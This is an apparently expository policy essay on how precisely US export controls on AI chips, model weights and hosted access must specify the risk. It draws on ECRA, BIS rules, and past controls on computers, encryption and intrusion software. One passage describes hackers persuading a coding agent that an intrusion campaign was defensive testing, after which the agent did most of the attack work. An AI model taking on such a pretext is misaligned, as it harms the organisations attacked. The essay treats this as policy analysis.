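# Export Controls on AI Chips and AI Models: How Precisely the Risk Must Be Named

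## How export controls work and what it means to name a risk

An export control is a legal rule against sending an item to certain foreign places or persons without a government licence. Governments apply such rules to weapons and to dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence, and since 2025 it has tried to restrict AI models as well. It has cited national security as the reason each time.

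That reason could mean that a spy agency will break into more company networks, or only that a rival country will grow stronger in some general way. People disagree about how much more a government should have to explain before it imposes an export control: who could do the harm, with what, by what route, and how much a licence requirement would help. The answer affects ordinary users. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), describes how a single letter from the US Commerce Department in June 2026 led the AI company Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer in the world.

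### The licensing machinery

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the legal basis for US controls on dual-use items. Unlike earlier export control statutes, it has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service points out in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

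Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, the part of the rulebook that sets out what exporters may not do, a sale needs no licence unless a rule requires one. Whether a licence is required depends on five facts: what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it, what they will use it for, and what else the exporter is doing to help, such as arranging finance for a weapons project.

List-based controls depend on the first two facts. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a code, a technical description and a reason for control. The most advanced AI chips, for instance, have the code 3A090. An exporter finds the code for its product, then checks the reason for control against the destination on the Country Chart to see whether it needs a licence. Goods under BIS's authority that match no entry are labelled EAR99, and exporters can generally ship them without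 a licence unless a rule about the buyer or the use applies.

BIS also has authority over goods outside the United States. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers American goods wherever they are, and foreign goods if restricted American parts make up more than a set share of their value (10 or 25 percent, depending on the destination). It also covers some goods made abroad with American technology, so a chip can need a US licence even if it never enters the United States.

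End-use and end-user controls depend on what an item will be used for and who will use it, rather than on its technical description. BIS forbids unlicensed exports of anything under its authority for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Section 744.22 of the rulebook does the same for military intelligence. An exporter who knows that an item, however ordinary, is meant for the military intelligence services of China, Russia or several other countries must apply for a licence, and BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse. The section names the services, including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

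The Entity List extends this approach to companies, research institutes and individuals. BIS's *Entity List* names them and lists the items for which each needs a licence. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes with the Treasury, decides who goes on it, and a listed company can write to ask for removal under a procedure BIS has published. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires officials to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a party has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS can also list an address without a name if it thinks that goods sent there are likely to end up elsewhere.

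BIS publishes all of these rules, but it sends an is-informed letter to a single company to notify it that a specified export now requires a licence. Rozenshtein writes that these letters are attractive because they take effect immediately, without a public comment period, and that BIS had earlier used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. BIS sent Anthropic one in June 2026. Under section 744.22, BIS can send a letter when there is "an unacceptable risk" that the item will reach a military intelligence service. This is the quickest of the instruments, and it also has the loosest standard of evidence because the clause has no equivalent of the Entity List's "articulable facts".

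Finally, sharing restricted technology within the United States can count as an export. If an engineer in California shows restricted source code to a foreign colleague, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. Disclosing it in conversation can also count. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule exempts disclosures to US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons such as refugees, but it still covers many people who work in AI laboratories on temporary visas.

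### Chips, weights and hosted access

Governments designed export controls for things that move from a seller to a buyer. Three things in AI could be controlled, and they differ in whether anyone can count, copy, trace or recover them.

Chips come closest to the traditional case because they are physical objects with an invoice. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, applicants for a licence to export AI chips must submit purchase orders. BIS officials can later visit the buyer to check that the chips are where they should be. The buyer cannot copy a chip without a semiconductor factory, but it can resell one, and BIS has no practical way to recall a chip that disappears into another country.

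Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. The weights are stored in a file that can be copied repeatedly, so counting copies is almost useless to an official. No one can trace or recall the file once it has spread, so any control has to work before the first copy gets out. The rulebook also excludes published information and software, which complicates control because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These models are called open-weight models.

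With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's servers, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The provider can count the requests, trace them to accounts, and cut an account off. Hosted access is the only one of the three that anyone can recall at will, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its models within hours. Even then, users keep the answers they have already received. Anthropic also could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans, so everyone lost access.

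The law does not match these practical differences. Rozenshtein thinks export controls fit weights best, since weights are the technology itself, and he doubts that remote use of a model counts as an export. The US government's legal authority is therefore strongest over weights, where a leak is irreversible, and weakest over remote use, where the provider could reverse a mistake the same day.

### The five parts of a threat model

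A threat model specifies which actor could do harm, with what capability and by what route, what harm would result, and how much the control would reduce that harm.

The worry that AI models help people hack could be stated vaguely as "Advanced models could help adversaries attack American networks, so their export needs a licence." This is probably true, but it is nearly impossible to test, and it would justify a control on almost any model, or on none.

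A real case supplies material for a better version. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a spying campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the hackers, who persuaded its coding agent that it was doing defensive security tests. They then left it an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations, from searching for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. An official who wanted to restrict hosted access on the strength of that case might write something like this (the wording is invented):

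> A state-sponsored group wants to steal data from foreign companies and agencies (actor). The best closed models can enter a poorly defended corporate network, move through it and collect data with little human help (capability). The group opens accounts with the provider under false names and tells the model that the work is security testing (route). It attacks about thirty organisations at a time and takes data from a few of them (harm). A licence requirement for foreign users would shut out members of the group who cannot pass as domestic customers. They would fall back on open-weight models, which in tests broke into a poorly defended corporate network about one time in ten, compared with six or seven times in ten for the best closed models (reduction).

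A sceptic could check, and perhaps refute, every sentence in it. The last part is the most open to challenge. Its figures come from a joint assessment by the British and American government AI testing institutes in July 2026, which Woodward and Rogoyski report. The testers compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with closed American models on a simulated corporate network. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, the ability to run any code it liked on the target, while the most capable closed models reached it about twenty times on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them than this gap suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski also judge that the gap is narrowing.

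The fifth part presents a further difficulty. The 2025 attackers used fairly unsophisticated, mostly open-source tools, and the campaigns analysts have seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Some of the harm would therefore have been possible without a leading model. An estimate of what a control achieves has to subtract that harm, and nobody knows exactly how much of it there is.

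Two concepts help with the subtraction. The older one is foreign availability, which means that the buyer can get an equivalent item from a source the control does not cover. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four tests. The item must be available in fact to the country in question, come from a non-US source, exist in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective, and be of comparable quality. For a rival country, sufficient quantity means enough to meet its military needs. If the Commerce Secretary finds that all four hold, the national security control is lifted unless the President overrides the finding. A President who does so must pursue negotiations with the supplying governments to close off the foreign source. BIS wrote the procedure under a 1979 statute that Congress largely repealed in 2018, though the text was still in the regulations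 in June 2026.

The quantity test is hard to apply to chips, because a foreign maker might produce a good product but only in small numbers. For an open-weight model the test is nearly trivial, because a buyer who downloads the model once can make as many copies as its computers can run.

The other concept, marginal risk, is the harm an item adds beyond what is possible with things already available. It is broader than foreign availability because the comparison covers everything an attacker could use, including domestic products and human skill. According to Rozenshtein, Anthropic argued in its defence in June 2026 that the vulnerabilities at issue were minor, already known to the government, and present in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This argument concerns marginal risk rather than foreign availability, since OpenAI is an American company and BIS could have sent it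 a letter as well.

### Precision about the harm and precision about the item

People who complain that an export control is vague may mean that the government has not explained what it is afraid of, or that an exporter cannot tell whether its product needs a licence. A rule can have one of these faults without the other.

Suppose BIS requires a licence for every chip above a certain speed. A manufacturer can measure its chip and know whether it needs a licence. BIS may still justify the rule with one sentence about military uses, without naming an actor or explaining how the chips would help. Section 744.22, by contrast, names actors down to the individual directorate and defines the military work it is meant to hinder, but it applies to "any item subject to the EAR". A company that sells office printers can therefore tell whom the government is worried about, but has no technical threshold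 to check its products against.

Confusing the two leads people to propose the wrong remedy. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), suggests that BIS could identify which technical features of AI models concern it and publish them under a temporary code that it uses for items awaiting a permanent entry on the control list. This would help AI developers plan their next releases, because they would know which thresholds to watch. But it would not specify what a foreign user is expected to do with a model above the threshold, or how much the licence requirement would hinder that use. Likewise, an excellent intelligence report on a hacking group would not help a developer decide which of its models to hold back.

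The two also have different audiences. Exporters have to know where the line is, so a precise line is of little use unless it is public. Part of the case about harm may be secret for good reasons, and Congress allowed for this. The government draws on classified information when it picks out new technologies to control, and under the U.S. Code at least half the members of the outside advisory committee should hold security clearances so that they can see it. A government can therefore have a complete threat model and publish only a thin one. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has happened or officials never worked the problem through.

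### What the law asks for

Congress set out the purposes of ECRA in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code. The United States is to use export controls "only to the extent necessary" and after fully considering their effect on the economy. National security controls are for items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of the United States. They should be "tailored to focus on those core technologies and other items" that could pose a serious threat.

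The U.S. Code calls for precision about both the item and the harm. Under one provision, effective controls require "a clear understanding both inside and outside" the government of what the list covers. In another, Congress makes several departments responsible for "identifying specific threats" and advising the President on how to counteract them.

However, these requirements cover the five parts of a threat model unevenly. Congress names the harms, including terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, dangerous foreign military programmes and the disruption of critical infrastructure. It requires a list of foreign persons and uses that threaten national security, which partly identifies the actor. The bar for capability is low, because an item need only be "capable of being used" to pose a serious threat. None of these provisions requires the government to describe a route to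 harm.

The fifth part, reduction, comes up in the section on "emerging and foundational technologies" (50 U.S.C. 4817), which is the natural home for a control on something as new as an AI model. Officials who pick out such technologies must take three factors into account:

- how far foreign countries are developing the technology themselves
- what effect a control may have on its development in the United States
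- how effective a control would be at "limiting the proliferation" of the technology to foreign countries

They must also allow a public comment period. The same section lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls by telling a single company that it needs a licence, and the department cited this power in its letter to Anthropic.

The third factor is weaker than it looks because it concerns whether the technology stays out of foreign hands, while a threat model must address whether the harm goes down. A licence rule could keep every foreign user away from an American model and still prevent very few intrusions if the attackers switched to a Chinese one. The first factor partly covers this problem. But "take into account" only requires an agency to consider the factors. The agency can do that and go ahead anyway, and courts have limited power to second-guess its decision.

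Congress used to limit the President's power to impose export controls more strictly. The pre-2018 statute, as reproduced by Justia, barred him from controlling goods that were freely available abroad in sufficient quantity and quality, unless he found adequate evidence for controlling them anyway. Another section, also on Justia, required him to determine that foreign policy controls were "likely to achieve the intended foreign policy purpose". ECRA's statement of policy only advises that controls one country imposes alone on widely available items "generally are less effective" and should be limited to protecting specific interests. ECRA does require a process to assess foreign availability and a "mechanism to address that disparity", but it does not require removing the control.

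ECRA requires its fullest account of risk for exports the government wants to allow. Before Commerce issues certain licences for a country that sponsors terrorism, Congress must receive a description of the items and their capabilities, the recipient's intended use, an analysis of the effect on the recipient's military capabilities, and a statement of whether its neighbours have comparable equipment. Together these cover most of a threat model, but ECRA requires nothing similar when the government uses its general powers to impose a control.

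The international standard is shorter and in some ways more exacting. It comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states (NTI, *Wassenaar Arrangement*) that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Under the selection criteria in its *Comp. of Best Practice Documents* (2018), a listed item should be a "major or key" element in a country's own development, production, use or improvement of military capabilities. The states then evaluate whether the item is available outside the group, whether they can control its export effectively, whether they can make "a clear and objective specification" of it, and whether another international regime already controls it.

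Advanced chips meet these criteria fairly well, but model weights are harder to fit. A government can probably specify a class of models, for example by the amount of computation used to train them, but it loses effective control once the weights leak, and some capable open-weight models come from China, which is not a Wassenaar member. Hosted access is a service, so criteria written for goods do not fit it well. Wassenaar members do have a provision for unlisted items that is similar in form to an is-informed letter, but its required scope is much narrower, covering military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

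Adding technologies to the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists also takes time, because its members decide by consensus. Congress planned for this delay in section 4817, which requires the State Department to propose each newly identified technology to the relevant international regime. If the regime has not listed the technology within three years, the agency in charge may consider whether national security still warrants a unilateral US control.

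## Computers, encryption and software controls from the 1990s to 2020

Before restricting AI chips, the United States restricted exports of fast computers, encryption and two kinds of specialised software. Officials gave a different kind of reason for each, and enough time has passed to see the results.

### High-performance computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of powerful computers to communist countries through a joint committee called CoCom. Washington had a separate agreement with Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers. When the two governments renewed it in 1991, the White House said it was particularly worried about nuclear weapons and missiles. President George H. W. Bush later added code-breaking, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare to the list. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University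 study written for the Commerce and Defense departments, recounts this history.

At first the two governments kept an informal list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they switched to a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating depends only on a computer's hardware, so a manufacturer could calculate it without knowing what the customer would run.

In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Most of Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while Iran, Iraq and Libya could buy almost nothing. China and Russia were in tier 3, where military buyers at first faced a lower threshold than civilian ones. The table gives the tier 3 thresholds from 1996 onwards and the general supercomputer threshold before that. The figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006)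 and *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), which is congressional testimony by Harold Johnson of the General Accounting Office (GAO), the agency that audits the government for Congress.

| Date | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
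| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years because ordinary computers kept reaching it. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that a new desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. In 1996, a Russian military laboratory would have needed a licence to buy a computer that fast.

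### The Stanford premises

Goodman and colleagues asked what would have to be true for such a control to make sense. They set out three basic premises:

- Some problems of great importance to national security require high-performance computers, and nobody can solve them properly without such machines.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to pursue those problems.
- The computers have features that make effective control possible.

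They argued that a control has no justification without important problems and capable adversaries, and cannot work unless the machines can be controlled. This is close to a threat model. It includes marginal risk, because a problem counts only if a rival cannot solve it with the computers it can already get. It also covers what else the rival would need, since a supercomputer that can design an advanced fighter is of little use to a country that cannot manufacture one.

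The Stanford researchers then turned the premises into a method for choosing a threshold. The lowest sensible threshold is the speed of the fastest computer that a government cannot keep from its rivals, either because companies sell it everywhere or because the rivals can build their own. The researchers looked for an upper limit by asking engineers and military users for the slowest machine on which they could still do each important job. The threshold should fall between the speed of the fastest uncontrollable computer and the speed needed for the least demanding important job that this computer cannot do. If it can do every important job, the control no longer serves its purpose.

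In mid-1995 the researchers put the fastest uncontrollable computers at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Important research and development work began to cluster at about 7,000 MTOPS, and military operations such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles at about 10,000. That left some room for a threshold, but the researchers expected uncontrollable machines to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They therefore recommended a new analysis at least once a year.

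The method rules out controls meant to prevent work such as designing the F-22 fighter. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the F-22's designers used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 1995, export controls could not effectively restrict machines more than four times as fast, so no workable threshold could have denied a rival the computing power needed for such work. Goodman and colleagues suspected that this was already true of most national security uses, or soon would be, but they called this a conjecture and had only about three months for the whole study.

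Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in 1998. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, they concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They easily found military uses for fast computers, but had difficulty finding ones that were extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that a lack of controllable computers would seriously hold back.

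### What the auditors found

The Clinton administration relied heavily on the 1995 study when it set the 1996 thresholds. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found two large gaps in that study. First, Goodman and colleagues offered no empirical evidence that computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable, and they used loose criteria, suggesting that a model became hard to track once its maker had sold between 200 and several thousand units. Second, they discussed only American military uses, although they had been asked to assess what other countries could do. Goodman explained that the US government did not systematically collect the information.

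The administration went ahead without filling the second gap. A former senior Defense Department official told GAO that his department had done no threat assessment because nobody had asked for one. Officials also could not explain why the licence threshold for military buyers in tier 3 was 2,000 MTOPS when the Stanford researchers considered any computer below 4,000 MTOPS uncontrollable.

In June 1998, two and a half years after the decision, the Energy Department produced a better answer by examining what faster computers would do for particular nuclear programmes. China stood to gain most, especially if a test ban forced it to rely on simulation. Russia would gain less because it already had so much testing experience. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS now that they had data from their May 1998 tests. A country building its first, simple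 weapon could manage with personal computers.

This more precise account of the harm did not make the control look more effective, because the machines most useful to India and Pakistan fell within the range that the Stanford researchers had already concluded could not be controlled effectively.

GAO, however, did not accept that those machines were beyond control. It found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market and had to obey US rules, and that Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. Countries in tier 3 could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. The Stanford researchers were instead thinking of what happens after about two years on open sale, when machines pass to second-hand buyers and their makers lose track of them. Both sides could have been right, since an American computer can be impossible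 to trace even if no foreign company makes an equivalent. Johnson told the Senate that export control law defined neither "widely available" nor "uncontrollable".

Congress tried to force a fuller explanation through a defence act for fiscal year 1998. A President who raised the threshold at which exporters had to notify the government of sales to tier 3 now had to report on foreign availability, all potential military uses at the new speed, and the effect of those uses on US security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that President Clinton's report of August 2000 did poorly on all three. The President's report mentioned 22 military applications, whereas the 1998 Stanford study had identified 172 that ran on computers up to the new level of 28,000 MTOPS. It did not assess how any of them would affect US security if another country acquired the machines. Instead, it said that most tier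 2 and tier 3 countries had little ability to use fast computers for military purposes. The Defense Department took that judgement from the 1998 study, which had stated that it could not answer the question because the government had supplied so little information.

Officials set the threshold by looking at what was about to go on sale. They expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so they chose 28,000. Johnson points out that the President had conceded the danger in his 1999 report. Uses for computers in the range it released from controls included aircraft design, radar and sensors for detecting submarines, and these computers would have needed controls if they had not been so common. Around the same time, BIS reported that the national security agencies could find "no definitive line" separating levels of computing power by military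 usefulness.

Clustering weakened the control further. A buyer could link many cheap computers, none of which needed a licence, and GAO found that people had reached about 70,000 MTOPS this way. An Indian facility on the Entity List advertised such a system. But scientists at Los Alamos cautioned that clusters are harder to run than to build, so a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS was not a full substitute for a single machine of that speed.

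GAO called the control ineffective, but it also called the case for loosening it inadequate. It held that nobody could decide whether to keep or drop the control until the Defense Department worked out which uses mattered. Johnson told the Senate that this work might even lead to a higher threshold.

The department never did this to GAO's satisfaction. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found the justification for the move to 190,000 MTOPS incomplete, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) made the same complaint about the next change. By then the Wassenaar states had agreed to replace MTOPS with weighted teraflops, another measure of speed, and BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought the new measure into American law.

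The control is still in force. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he would like to end it because no meaningful standard existed, but the defence act prevented him, and in 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions. BIS (2023) amended the computer entry in February 2023, and that October BIS raised the threshold for related software and technology from 15 to 24 weighted teraflops. Few exports fall under the control, though. In fiscal year 2005 the Commerce Department approved 13 licence applications for such computers, worth about $4.4 million. When BIS wanted to keep Intel processors out of Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015, it put the centres on the Entity List.

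### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In the early 1990s the United States treated most encryption products as munitions, but from 1992 companies could export mass-market software under lighter rules if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys.

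The government's worry about encryption was easier to state than its worry about computers. If foreigners encrypted their messages well, American intelligence agencies could no longer read them. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by an expert committee at the height of the dispute, identified two purposes behind the rules. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption. The other, which officials talked about less, was to give the government a look at commercial products and some influence over them, since companies had to submit their products for review before exporting them.

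The 40-bit limit was exact, and the State Department tested a product against it by sending the company a sample message and a key and checking that the product encrypted the message correctly. But the committee could not find "a specific analytical basis" for choosing 40 bits, and concluded that the number was most likely a political compromise. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit message in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same a few months later with a single $83,000 machine.

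The committee observed that major powers wrote their own encryption, and that some foreign targets already used systems that were unbreakable in practice. Export rules could not affect either group. The rules could only affect people who would use strong encryption if it came built into their software but would not go looking for it. That group may have been large and useful to an intelligence agency, but it is rather different from the hostile governments that people think of when they hear "national security".

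Both sides had evidence about how available encryption was abroad. By March 1996, Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide and considered the foreign ones about as good as the American ones. Supporters of the controls replied that few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in, and that American firms made over half of the world's information technology sales. The committee agreed that the controls had somewhat slowed the spread of encryption. It also noted that hardly anyone used encryption even in the United States, where no such rules applied, so some of the controls' apparent success was probably due to lack of interest.

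The controls also weakened security. Many companies sold Americans the weaker encryption allowed for export because they did not want to make two versions of a product. One multinational told the committee that intruders had copied files from its office in China, where the export rules had made it hard to install encryption.

The National Research Council committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually but not abolishing them. It said that products using the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard, which has about 65,000 times as many possible keys as 40-bit encryption, should be easy to export if their makers gave the government technical details in confidence. It also said that the public could follow the broad policy argument without access to classified information, and it withheld none of its findings as classified.

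President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list at the end of 1996. For the next two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The administration announced a much larger change in September 1999. From January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers in nearly every country after a single technical review. By then, lawsuits were challenging the licensing of source code on free-speech grounds.

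Nobody had disproved the harm to intelligence, but the government accepted more of it because the controls were costing American companies more and doing less to delay the spread of encryption. It kept the review, which served the less public of the two purposes the committee had identified.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added an entry on "intrusion software". It responded to an unusually concrete harm. Researchers had found commercial spyware from companies such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team on the devices of dissidents and journalists, and campaigners wanted governments to stop its sale to repressive states.

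The entry did not mention dissidents or repressive states, however. Its drafters had to describe a product, and they defined it by technique. Intrusion software was software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to either extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that it would run instructions supplied from outside. The drafters controlled the systems used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

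Defenders use the same techniques. A researcher who discovers a flaw often writes a short program that exploits it to prove the flaw is real, and many such programs fit the definition. Explaining the method privately to a software company in another country could count as an export of controlled technology. Under the deemed export rule, so could explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same office. Companies that sell tools for testing a customer's own network had a similar problem.

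BIS published a draft American version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for products that could use previously unknown flaws. Security companies and researchers objected in more than 250 comments. Many said the rule would slow the repair of the flaws that spyware depends on. BIS dropped the draft, and in 2016 the US government went back to the Wassenaar states to renegotiate the text.

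By December 2017 they had agreed on a narrower version. It covers systems for the "command and control" of intrusion software rather than anything that communicates with it, and it exempts technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. BIS adopted it in October 2021, with a broad licence exception for most non-government customers, and the rule took effect in March 2022. European members had applied the original text in the meantime, and in 2016 Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general licence to sell outside the European Union. The first version was therefore of some use against the companies it was aimed at, but it also covered a great many other people.

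### Geospatial imagery software

On 6 January 2020 BIS imposed one of its first controls aimed specifically at AI. It covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model that is good at recognising images, to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery and point clouds. (A point cloud is a three-dimensional set of measurements, often from a laser scanner.) A licence was necessary for every destination except Canada, but only if the software met all four of these conditions:

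- It has a graphical interface in which the user can pick out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative examples.
- It reduces variation between the positive examples by standardising their scale, colour and rotation.
- It trains the network on the examples to detect the object.
- It uses the trained network to find the object in imagery by matching rotational patterns.

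A developer could check a product against this list in an afternoon. The list did not cover software that had no graphical interface or that handled rotation in another way.

BIS said much less about the danger. It used 0Y521, a temporary code for any item that gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that the government wants to control for foreign policy reasons. BIS did not name a country, a military task or a reason why these four features mattered more than others, though it is easy to see how software that finds vehicles in satellite pictures could help an army choose targets. It also did not explain what a foreign army would lose, given that anyone could download general tools for training image-recognition models.

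The code lasts for one year. BIS can extend it twice if the United States has proposed the item to an international regime. Any further extension requires a senior Commerce official to find that national security or foreign policy calls for it. BIS renewed the geospatial control in January 2021, but the Wassenaar states never adopted a matching entry. In December 2021 they agreed on four other technologies that BIS then added to its permanent list as emerging or foundational. The geospatial control had expired by January 2023 unless the official made the required finding.

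### Which controls lasted

Three of the four controls survive in some form, and the geospatial control is the likely exception. It had the tightest definition, so defining the item precisely does not seem to protect a control. The computer threshold and the 40-bit limit were just as easy to apply, but the government had to abandon one number after another as technology moved past them.

How precisely the harm was described also does not explain which controls survived. GAO complained for eight years that nobody had shown how countries of concern would use fast computers, but the export control on those computers outlasted the complaints because Congress would not repeal it. The harm from exporting encryption was clear and probably real, yet the government gave up most of the restrictions.

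Intrusion software is the best case for precision, although the precision that mattered was about how the item was connected to the harm. Governments knew quite well whom they wanted to protect, but the 2013 text described techniques that both attackers and defenders use. The text became workable after negotiators partly distinguished the two groups by exempting people who report flaws and respond to attacks.

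Other explanations fit the four cases at least as well. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, argues that controls imposed by the United States alone eventually become ineffective and counterproductive. Of the four, only the geospatial rule lacked allied support. The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM, 2023) attributes the results of past dual-use controls to the security and economic context, the nature of the technology, how far it had developed and spread, and what the interested parties wanted. It does not include how well officials described the threat. Four cases are too few to choose between these explanations, and encryption fits Wolf's only partly, since allied governments controlled it as well and the strict American limits still did not last.

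Survival is also a lenient measure of success for a computer control that produced 13 approved licences in a year. The Stanford premises provided a stricter one, under which officials would end the control once computers whose export they could not control were fast enough for every use that mattered. None of the four controls contained such a rule. The geospatial control came closest because it had an expiry date, but that date was set without regard to whether the danger had passed.

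## The chip controls of October 2022 to December 2024

In February 2015 BIS restricted sales of American computer parts to four Chinese institutions, regardless of the parts' speed. One was the National University of Defense Technology, a military university that had built two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, with American processors. The others were the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, which housed the machines. *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) gives the reason that officials believed the two supercomputers played a part in "nuclear explosive activities". Sellers now needed a licence to send the four institutions anything under BIS's authority, including Intel's Xeon processors.

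The notice contained most of a threat model. It named the actor, the machines, the American parts inside them and the harm, but did not address how far the listing would set back Chinese nuclear work. Officials did foresee how listed buyers might respond, and skipped the usual public comment period partly because a warning would give those buyers time to set up aliases and change addresses.

According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an October 2022 paper by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the listing ended direct sales but did nothing to stop the Chinese military from buying through shell companies. The university went on to build new supercomputers that were among the best in the world and still ran on the latest Intel Xeon chips. This is good evidence that buyers can get around a list of names. It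 is weaker evidence of how much they can buy that way, because a few supercomputers are a small order for Intel, and a network that can supply them might not be able to supply a whole industry.

BIS kept using this method for several more years. In April 2021 it listed four more supercomputing centres and three Chinese chip organisations, including the processor designer Phytium (BIS, 2021).

### Denying chips to a whole country

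In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped trying to separate military from civilian buyers of the best chips. Allen's paper gives one of the fullest public explanations. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government tries to remove the barriers between its armed forces and its civilian companies and laboratories. If that works, the military can get anything a Chinese technology company can buy. American sellers cannot tell where their chips will end up, and the Xeon case suggested that banning only military buyers would fail. Allen concluded that the only realistic way to keep the chips from the Chinese military was to stop selling them to China.

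A countrywide ban makes evasion through shell companies harder, though it does not end it. A front company in Shenzhen can buy chips openly and pass them to a neighbour if the ban covers only listed companies, but under a countrywide ban someone has to deceive a seller abroad and then get the chips across a border. Allen's argument is strongest if this added difficulty is large, and nobody had measured it in 2022.

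Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government would restrict few technologies but guard them closely. He also changed the goal. The government had previously used a "sliding scale" and been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of China, but it now wanted "as large a lead as possible". One commenter quoted both phrases to BIS, which replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that technology useful for the most sensitive military work was advancing too fast for the old approach.

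The two parts of Sullivan's policy do not fit together very well. A small yard needs a test for what to leave uncontrolled, but a government that wants the largest possible lead can always find a reason to control one more thing. The new goal also broke with the practice of the 1990s, when officials raised the computer threshold each time ordinary machines caught up with it. From October 2022 to December 2024, BIS never raised its main limit on chip speed, although chips on sale elsewhere became several times faster.

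Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, took the reasoning further than BIS did. They wrote that China's ability to make advanced chips and supercomputers was itself a security risk, "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". If so, there is no need to trace a chip to a weapon, though a critic could ask why the same reasoning would not cover electricity or steel. Wolf had doubts about controls that one country imposes alone, but he and Rasser supported these on the understanding that Japan and the Netherlands would soon follow.

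### Objections and replies

The first complaint was about money. Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, according to an estimate that Allen cites. Companies told BIS that they spent their Chinese revenue on the research that kept them ahead. BIS agreed that trade with China was valuable and said it had kept the controls focused for that reason, but it said such concerns could not deter it from protecting national security.

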